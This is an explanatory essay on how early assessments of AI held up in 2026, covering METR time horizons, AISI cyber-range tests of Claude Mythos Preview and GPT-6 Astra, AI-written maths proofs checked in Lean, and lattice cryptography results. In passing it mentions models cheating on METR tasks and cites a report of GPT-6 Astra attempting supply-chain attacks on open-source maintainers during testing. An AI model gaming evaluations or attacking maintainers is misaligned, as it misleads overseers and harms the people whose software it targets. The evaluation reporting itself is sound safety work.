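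The people whose completion times METR uses also don't know the projects they are working on. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer, not by an experienced employee. Models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole rather than with automatic tests.

This gap is the best explanation for a discrepancy that *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) described in November. Naam compared the lengths of real research tasks that models completed inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from other benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had not measured those horizons itself, and real research is a different kind of work from its test tasks. The comparison is a good reason not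 to apply the chart to ordinary research, but it does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

### The limit of the task suite

The larger problem in 2026 was that METR ran out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the new suite "nearly saturated" within weeks of its release. A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. In time-horizon estimates, saturation also moves the 50% point beyond the length of most tasks, so the estimate depends more on the assumed curve and less on results.

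On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 66 hours, was already far above that limit. It is best read as a sign that METR could not set an upper bound, not as a length of task the model might manage. METR's June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol had the same problem, and it also depended on how METR counted cheating.

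Mythos Preview was the last model on that version of the chart. On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published an update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did better at coding than at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

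The new tasks let METR measure longer time horizons, but the older sources of error remain. The human times for the longest tasks are estimates, and estimated times were the noisiest part of the previous suite. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with human time in the same way beyond the lengths METR had tested. If there is another range, among the longer tasks, where difficulty barely rises with human time, a modest improvement in a model could again look like a large jump on the chart.

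## The first cyber assessments of Claude Mythos Preview

METR struggled to measure how long a task Claude Mythos Preview could complete, but the public debate about the model was over hacking. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and decided not to release it to the public because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that only a handpicked group of technology and security companies would get access until Anthropic had safeguards for the most dangerous abilities. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* gives the number of companies as roughly 50. They joined Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits to partners looking for flaws in important software.

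Anthropic claimed a leap in both finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats as separate skills. Finding a vulnerability means spotting a weakness in a program, for example by reading its code. Developing an exploit means working out how to use a known weakness to make the program do something it should not. An attacker needs both, but a test of one is poor evidence about the other.

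Outsiders could check very little at first. According to daily.dev's summary of Anthropic's technical post, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, and publishing their details would have helped attackers. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in saying the model was too dangerous to release, since that makes it seem very capable. Anthropic corrected the system card a day after publishing it, but the corrections did not concern hacking. One removed a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview that had come from Claude Opus 4.6.

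### The British institute's two reports

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the first detailed outside evaluation about a week after the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden flag. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

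The other tests used cyber ranges, simulated networks on which an attack takes many linked steps. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview never finished the second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary computers.

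In AISI's tests, the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks on its own, and that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model "can’t reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". This went too far, because AISI had not tested the model on a hardened network and had no evidence either way.

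AISI published a second report, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, on May 13. AISI had received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, the same as the older checkpoint.

The increase from three successes to six is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of about 45%, a gap of three or more would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time with ten attempts each. The newer checkpoint's results on other benchmarks and the first completions of Cooling Tower both make a real improvement more likely.

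Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that the model appeared to have gained new capabilities. However, Epoch AI identifies the stronger checkpoint as the one Glasswing partners had been able to use since April 7. If that is right, the partners' model had not improved between the two reports, and AISI had just tested it later. The April figures were correct for the checkpoint AISI had tested, but they were already out of date for the model in use when they were published. They remained the main independent figures for about a month.

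### What the sceptics had tested

The best-known objection came from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, an open-source program for transferring data. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) called the hype around the model "primarily marketing" and reported no evidence that it found more advanced flaws than earlier AI tools had. Stenberg never used the model directly. In a passage quoted on the link-sharing site bubbles.town, he says he signed a contract for access, waited for weeks and was then offered a scan run by someone else.

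That scan reported five security flaws, and the curl developers confirmed one, of low severity. Stenberg still thought the report was good. It described about twenty bugs in all, explained them well and contained barely any false alarms.

curl was an unusually hard test for a new tool. daily.dev's summary of the post lists three AI products, from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI, that had already scanned the code and led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes. Stenberg acknowledged that the earlier tools had had more and easier bugs to find, so comparing the numbers was not entirely fair. One scan of a heavily checked program is also little guide to what the model would find in software that nobody had scanned before, and it did not measure exploit development at all.

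But curl still had flaws to find. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* describes a later release that fixed 18 more, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity, after a community effort to find them. One had been in curl for 25 years, so it was there when Mythos Preview scanned the code. This supports Stenberg's low opinion of that scan, though a longer or differently organised one might have found more.

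Epoch AI reports a different objection from AISLE, a startup, which claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. If so, those examples do not show that Mythos Preview could do something new. But a flaw is easier to recognise when somebody already knows that it exists and roughly where it is, so the claim is weaker evidence that a small model could have found the same flaws unaided in a large program. AISLE also had an interest in the answer, because its own product had scanned curl.

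The security company XBOW had direct access and assigned ten experts to test the model. According to The Decoder, XBOW called Mythos Preview "a major advance" and found that it missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it also had access to the source code. The model did less well on tasks that required judgement, such as deciding whether a command was safe to run. It was also expensive. After accounting for estimated running costs, Mythos Preview was not the best choice on XBOW's benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 often produced equal or better results for less money when given more time. A buyer concerned with cost per flaw could therefore draw a different conclusion from the same test than a security official concerned with what a well-funded attacker could do.

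Stenberg's experience with AI tools changed a good deal over the rest of the year. By autumn, curl was receiving so many credible AI-assisted reports that from October 26 the project asked people to submit less serious flaws in public. *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes the results of a November scan of the code by Anthropic's free scanning service. The service reported 45 vulnerabilities, of which the developers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were real bugs but not security flaws, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. The same service had earlier found a high-severity flaw, one of the worst in curl for a long time. Anthropic does not seem to disclose which model the service uses, so these results cannot be used to judge Mythos Preview. They do show that a verdict from May on what AI could find in curl was a poor guide to what it would find by the end of the year.

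### How Epoch AI explained the disagreement

On June 11, two days after Anthropic released Mythos 5, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The checkpoint that partners received was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), which puts it where the trend would be in about November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

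Many people had nevertheless concluded in the spring that the two models were about equally good. Epoch AI found two reasons for this. One was that some published scores for Mythos Preview came from the early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5. AISI's range results fit this explanation, since the early checkpoint and GPT-5.5 each finished The Last Ones three times in ten. People who thought the models were equal and people who thought Mythos Preview was far ahead could both have been right, because they were describing different versions of Mythos Preview.

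The other reason was saturation, meaning that several of the benchmarks people first used to compare the models were too easy for both. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 90 are easy for any leading model and five are impossible because their instructions are faulty (these numbers are invented). A model that solves one of the remaining five scores 91%, and a model that solves four scores 94%. The second model is much better at hard tasks, but the scores differ by only three points. Epoch AI allowed for faulty tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark built from old software flaws, after finding that about 5% of its descriptions were too vague. The gap between the models became clearer on two newer and harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

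Epoch AI called the index's result on exploit development unambiguous, which is slightly too strong. The intervals for the two models overlap between 3 and 5 months, and some of the scores come from the developers. But AISI's ranges were among the tests with the biggest jumps, and AISI does not sell a model. The finding also matches the reason Anthropic later gave for its caution. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic post from May 22, that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks had worried them more than its ability to find them.

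The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear, partly because no unsaturated benchmark measured this ability. Epoch AI therefore counted the serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Partners were also enthusiastic. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though it had not found entirely new kinds of flaw.

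However, Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching. The count might have risen almost as much if companies had spent the same money on older models, but nobody ran that comparison. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. That can save people much work, since somebody has to check every report.

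So Anthropic's claim of a leap was well supported for writing exploits but unproven for finding flaws. Because Stenberg's evidence concerned only finding flaws, it could not justify dismissing the whole claim as marketing.

### How fast cyber ability was growing

AISI also revised its estimate of how fast time horizons are growing. It calculates them much as METR does, but for tasks in which a model finds and exploits weaknesses in small test systems, and mostly at an 80% success rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, its internal estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Horizons would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

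Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. AISI did not know whether this was the start of a new trend or an isolated jump. AISI had revised its estimate upward once and then reported two models that exceeded the revised estimate, though The Decoder wrote that it had revised the estimate twice.

AISI tested how much the 4.7-month figure depended on any one model by leaving out a single model at a time. The results ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, well below 8 months. AISI also calculated that METR's results for software tasks implied a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period, which gives the estimate some independent support.

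The horizons were less reliable than the growth rate, for the same reason as METR's. Only six of AISI's tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks could not show at what length it would begin to fail. It did so even though AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task in order to compare new models with old ones. On the ranges, AISI allowed 100 million. Without the lower limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Anyone who read the published horizon as the most a model could do would have been misled, although AISI stated plainly that the limit led it to underestimate the models' ability.

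### The hardened network in December

AISI wrote in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy, and it built a series of harder ones with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. On December 1 it reported results from the hardest, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network whose design had passed a security review. It has no deliberately planted way in, unlike The Last Ones, which has a built-in route that a capable attacker can follow.

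AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its last run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier OpenAI model that METR assessed in June, failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168.

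These numbers are much firmer than those from April. At 95% confidence, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, while 12 in 12 imply a rate above about 74%. It is less clear what the test measured. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe what an ordinary customer could do. No defenders were watching the network, and AISI disclosed that a setup mistake had given the models more access at the start than intended.

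The setup mistake was a design error, but AISI disclosed it with the result, so the correction time was zero. The mistake may have made the network easier to attack than a real one with the same protections. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the mistake cannot explain why that model failed and its successors did not. The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how the Astra models would do against a particular company.

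*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that its observed abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This finding and AISI's can both be right, though they look like opposites, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. AISI's network had stronger controls than its predecessors but no active defence, and Irregular used different targets.

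The difference matters because OpenAI uses the same word in its safety rules. A model reaches the company's "Critical" level if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI first said it could not rule out this level for Astra and later assigned it. AISI thinks the Zero Energy result supports that rating.

The results from Irregular also show how much a ranking depends on the difficulty of the test. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol looked almost equal on Irregular's individual network attack challenges, scoring 100% and 94%. On Zero Energy, one of the two models always succeeded and the other never did.

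### How long the findings stayed current

Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". The benchmarks that had settled the argument over Mythos Preview were also soon saturated. In June, Epoch AI had listed ExploitBench among the new tests that were not yet saturated, but Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on it.

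| Finding | Date | What overtook it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber horizons double every 8 months | November 2025 | AISI's estimate of 4.7 months | About 3 months |
| No model can finish Cooling Tower | Mid-April 2026 | The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint | About 4 weeks |
| Models have beaten only undefended ranges with a planted route | May 2026 | The Astra models on Zero Energy | Under 7 months |
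| ExploitBench still separates the best models | June 2026 | GPT-6 Astra's perfect score | Under 6 months |

noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the model had a perfect score on ExploitBench but scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. The perfect score therefore did not mean that the model could exploit any flaw it met. The newer flaws may have been harder, or the model may have seen the older ones in its training data. Either way, renewing the tasks made it possible to use the saturated benchmark to distinguish between models again.

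Statements about what models could not do became outdated fastest. AISI's statement that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking weakly defended networks is still true, because it set a minimum, which better models and testing could only raise. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, expected the whole dispute to become outdated quickly, predicting in the spring that within a year Mythos would "probably look quite dumb" beside newer models.

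### What governments did

The British response in April was mostly advice. In its first report, AISI told organisations to install security updates, restrict access, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs, and directed them to a basic protection scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre. It cited its finding that the model could exploit poorly protected systems. Acting on the advice carried little risk, since the precautions would have been sensible even if Mythos Preview had turned out to be no better than GPT-5.5. Constantin reports that after the Zero Energy result in December, the Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

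The Decoder reported in May that the US government was already testing Mythos Preview, while the European Union apparently had no access. European officials therefore had to rely on what Anthropic, its partners and the British institute chose to publish.

In June, the US government went beyond testing. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes an executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

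The order came about two months after the Mythos announcement, so the model could plausibly have influenced it, but the timing alone does not prove that it did. Nor does timing prove what caused the Commerce Department's action, which came three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, presumably the two models concerned. Few evaluators can finish a new test in three days, so if officials relied on measurements of those models, someone had probably made them before the release.

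The public evidence suggested that Mythos 5 was only slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic describing it as "only modestly above" Mythos Preview on tests such as exploit development. On one benchmark of complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs and Mythos Preview in 29.2%. Officials may have had other evidence, or they may have worried more about how many people could use the new models than about how capable the models were.

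Anthropic's customers got the models back on July 1, after 19 days. New safeguards or an agreement with the company could have led to the reversal, so it does not prove that the withdrawal rested on a mistaken assessment. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much any of the Mythos assessments influenced these decisions. The FDA, by contrast, eventually listed the evidence behind its hydroxychloroquine authorisation.

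## Quick checks of AI results in mathematics and cryptography

Officials who wanted to judge Mythos Preview needed access to the model or had to rely on people who had it. A mathematical proof is easier to check because specialists can read it without the model that wrote it, and a correct proof stays correct when a better model comes out. Errors should therefore be found sooner in mathematics than in most other assessments of AI, and several have been found since October 2025.

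### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which are open. In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on 11 others, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

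Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. The site had listed them as open because Bloom knew of no solution. Weil deleted the post. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) dates the episode to the weekend of October 18 and 19. By Monday, Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025) had reported both the claim and Bloom's reply, so the correction took a few days at most.

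The claim was an overstatement because it left out the words "listed as". The correction came quickly because the older papers were publicly available and the person who kept the list saw the post. Olson then also overstated his case, writing that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own", when it was people at OpenAI who had presented the solutions as new. Finding the papers was still useful, since even Bloom had missed them.

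### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI warned in an accompanying file that results without a formal, computer-checkable proof might contain errors. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026).

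OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify assumptions, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026).

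A wrong sign is a reporting error, but in a proof it can be fatal, because every later step depends on the earlier ones.

The table draws on Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post, which found that about 45% of the papers in the release came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The other 397 or so papers had no Lean code.

| What is counted | Calculation | Rate |
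|---|---|---|
| Papers withdrawn | 3 of 722 | 0.4% |
| Papers withdrawn, among those without Lean code | 3 of about 397 | 0.8% |
| Papers withdrawn or revised | 17 of 722 | 2.4% |
| Theorems with Lean code that does not state the paper's main result | about 38 of 290 | 13% |

As the last row shows, a reader who sees Lean code beside a paper can't assume that a computer has checked the paper's main result. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. These gaps are not errors, since OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result.

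The error rate is at least 0.4%. Like the retraction rates for COVID-19 papers, this figure includes only errors that somebody found. It also excludes errors that OpenAI could repair, and mostly reflects a single day of scrutiny. Xena still counted three withdrawals on November 12, five weeks later, which is mildly encouraging, but it is hard to know how many specialists had read the other papers closely by then. If a specialist needed one week (an invented figure) to check each of the 397 papers without Lean code, one person would need about eight years to check them all.

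A random sample would give a better estimate. If specialists checked 60 papers picked at random and found no fatal error, the true rate would very probably be below 5%. That's a much weaker claim than a rate of 0.4%, but the sample would support it.

The withdrawals also do not show that Lean code made the other papers safer. None of the three withdrawn papers included Lean code, but all three failed because of the same error. An error occurring at random would have a 55% chance of being among the papers without code.

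Some mathematicians objected to how much checking the release required of them. 金融界 quotes an association set up to defend human mathematics as saying that mathematicians had not asked for this work and that posting more than 700 documents at once was a display of power. OpenAI replied that it welcomed scrutiny and corrected or withdrew papers when it found errors. Both points are fair. OpenAI corrected the papers quickly, but a model can write in hours a paper that takes a person much longer to read.

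### What Lean checks

Lean can take over part of that reading. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. Mathematicians usually build on Mathlib, a large library of formalised mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic and a few basic axioms. It would therefore reject a step with a wrong sign that a tired referee might miss.

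An author can still leave gaps in a Lean file. The word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and an extra axiom can assume the hard part. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* looked for such gaps in ten formalised results and found none in the main files. Anyone can repeat that search and also check the proofs with a second, independent kernel. The second check is useful because Lean's developers have had to fix a soundness bug, which can let a checker accept a false proof.

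It is harder to check that the statement in the file is the theorem the paper announces. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A careless author might write in Lean that the equation has no solutions in natural numbers. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that statement is false.

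Lean would accept that statement as a well-formed sentence but reject any proof of it, so the author would soon notice the mistake. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous because it may be true and easy to prove. Lean will then accept the proof even though nobody has proved the announced theorem.

This is harder to spot in a long statement. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. A company called Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked all of them. The best evidence that they were right was that the proof went through, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. But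 a wrong definition could also have left the theorem true and weaker than intended, and a successful proof is poor evidence against that.

Running the check can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code and asked a mathematician to look at it. The mathematician's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to lend one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

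The whole checking process can be very fast when the statement to be proved is clear and there are enough volunteers. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of Claude. Linford (2026), in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude*, reports that dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of Lean code and that the Lean community certified the proof as correct within a day. Nobody had to argue about what the proof should show, which helped, because Mathlib already contained a short statement of the hypothesis.

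Most people who accept such a proof will never read it. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority." That is true, but Lean's authority is easier to test than Surgisphere's was, because a doubter can rerun a Lean proof and nobody outside Surgisphere could rerun its analysis.

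### Novelty and credit

Lean cannot check whether a theorem is new. If someone had formalised the ten old solutions that GPT-5 found in 2025, Lean would have accepted them, and Weil's claim would still have been wrong. Somebody has to search the literature and decide how much the new proof draws on earlier work.

In August, before the October release, Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported on a dispute over credit in OpenAI's mathematics papers. OpenAI said that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and would make small updates to the paper. The critics also wanted the company to meet the same academic standards as everyone else.

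OpenAI then listed itself as the only author of all 722 manuscripts. Friedman points out that mathematicians very rarely treat a company as an author. Because no person is listed, a reader who suspects a missing citation has no named author to ask.

### The Yang–Mills proof

The weak-statement problem and the credit problem both came up in OpenAI's best-known result in physics. In late October 2026, the company announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) traces theories of this type to a 1954 paper by Yang and Mills. Physicists use them to describe the forces between particles, but for decades had no proof that the quantum version was mathematically well defined.

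OpenAI gave its Yang-Mills proof to five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, who checked it before anything became public. On November 3 they were comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones. By November 12 they had affirmed the Lean proof, but the 1,147-page written version was still unreleased (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*).

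On November 25, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) described the check in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. A computer had verified that the formal proof was valid, but the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory the company had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The committee accepted the proof but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

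The weak theorem was a design error, but it did no known harm because the committee found it before the proof came out. OpenAI chose the committee, which is a reason for caution, but a panel that wanted to please the company would be unlikely to have published both faults.

This care meant that nobody else could examine the material, and the committee acknowledged "a good deal of controversy" over its decision to withhold it. It still thinks a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, but decided that physicists as a whole should set such a policy. In the meantime, it released everything else OpenAI had sent, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it knew of. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* shows that the existence proof was only one part of a larger set of claims about particle physics, so readers can infer little about the rest from the proof's acceptance.

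### The lattice cryptography results

In cryptography, a correct theorem may not settle whether anyone's data is at risk, which is the question that matters most to the public. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published mathematical results about lattice cryptography, a leading approach to protecting data from future quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has based two important standards on it, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. The most prominent result was a theoretical quantum attack on some forms of lattice cryptography.

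Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported on November 29 that people online were speculating about AI breakthroughs in code-breaking, although there was no public evidence of a practical break. The new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) consists of 21 cryptographers who serve in a personal capacity and advise on how to disclose and respond to such discoveries. Some members had helped design the encryption standards under discussion, so they had relevant expertise but also a stake in whether those standards were secure.

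CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out on the same day as the papers, so the public got the claim and an outside opinion of it together. Anthropic had shared its results with several of the reviewers on November 16, which gave them two weeks to examine them. The reviewers used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate its cost.

The group concluded that, against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the attack "requires vastly more computation than the best previously known attacks", which were already far from practical. It advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards because the older systems are much easier for a quantum computer to break.

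The group estimated the computation needed for the attack as it stood in November, and expected others to improve the attack soon. It is still unclear whether those improvements will make the standards easier to break. The group therefore recommended choosing the highest security level that each application can support and designing systems so that one scheme can quickly replace another. It also urged NIST to standardise alternatives based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. People mainly protecting their own designs would be unlikely to recommend this.

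Anthropic also reported finding no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. The group treated part of this as meaningful evidence of security, but how much a failed search shows depends on the effort put into it. The group asked AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much work they had put into each.

Early coverage was mostly measured. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, told readers on the first day that there was no reason to worry. Two days later, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, called the result "completely theoretical" and thought it had received too much attention. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. But it urged organisations to adopt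 the standards faster, and called for earlier projections to be reviewed because AI was advancing so fast.

The two messages are consistent, but they were easy to confuse because a separate warning had come out the day before. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US officials had announced other weaknesses discovered by AI companies, which affected some cryptography already in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

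The companies had not published those weaknesses, so outsiders could not check them as CIRG had checked the lattice results. In a post he described as hastily drafted, Valsorda tried to infer from the wording of the official advice which older systems were affected. His reading may well be right, but other cryptographers without access to the findings can only compare it with the same few documents.

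## What the cases share, where they differ, and how far to trust a quick assessment

Quick findings about drugs, variants, AI models and proofs went wrong in different ways, though a few held up well. The table lists the main findings. It leaves out COVID-19 preprints and rapid reviews because researchers studied those as groups, measuring how often they changed or went wrong.

| Quick finding | Kind of error | Direction | Correction time | Influence before correction | Did the main conclusion stand? |
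|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine clears the virus (Marseille) | Design error and overreach | Too favourable | 2 weeks to the first official criticism, 11 weeks to a decisive trial, almost 5 years to retraction | Part of the case for a US emergency authorisation; wide prescribing | No |
| Hydroxychloroquine raises deaths (Surgisphere) | Closest to a design error | Too unfavourable | 14 days | WHO and French trials stopped enrolling patients | Harm not established; lack of benefit confirmed by other evidence |
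| Dexamethasone saves lives (RECOVERY) | Reporting error | Too uncertain | 6 days | British treatment changed the same day | Yes |
| Alpha grows 71% faster | Interval too narrow | Too certain | About 11 weeks | Tighter restrictions in England | Yes |
| Omicron is about as severe as Delta | Overreach | Too severe | 6 days | None known | No |
| DeepSeek made R1 for under $6 million | Overreach by readers | Too cheap | Close to zero | Part of a $589 billion fall in Nvidia's value | No, though DeepSeek's own figure was sound |
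| Llama 4 ranks second | Design error | Too favourable | 3 to 6 days | Unknown | No |
| GPT-5 is weak and progress is stalling | Design error and overreach | Too unfavourable | 1 day for the router fault, no clear date for the stall | Unknown | Mostly not |
| Claude Opus 4.6 has a 14.5-hour time horizon | Reporting error | Too high | 11 days, though the underlying mistake was older | None known | Yes |
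| Mythos Preview can attack weakly defended networks | Expired finding | Too low | About 4 weeks | Security advice in Britain | Yes, as a minimum |
| The hype about Mythos Preview is mostly marketing | Overreach | Too dismissive | About a month | Unknown | Not for writing exploits; unclear for finding flaws |
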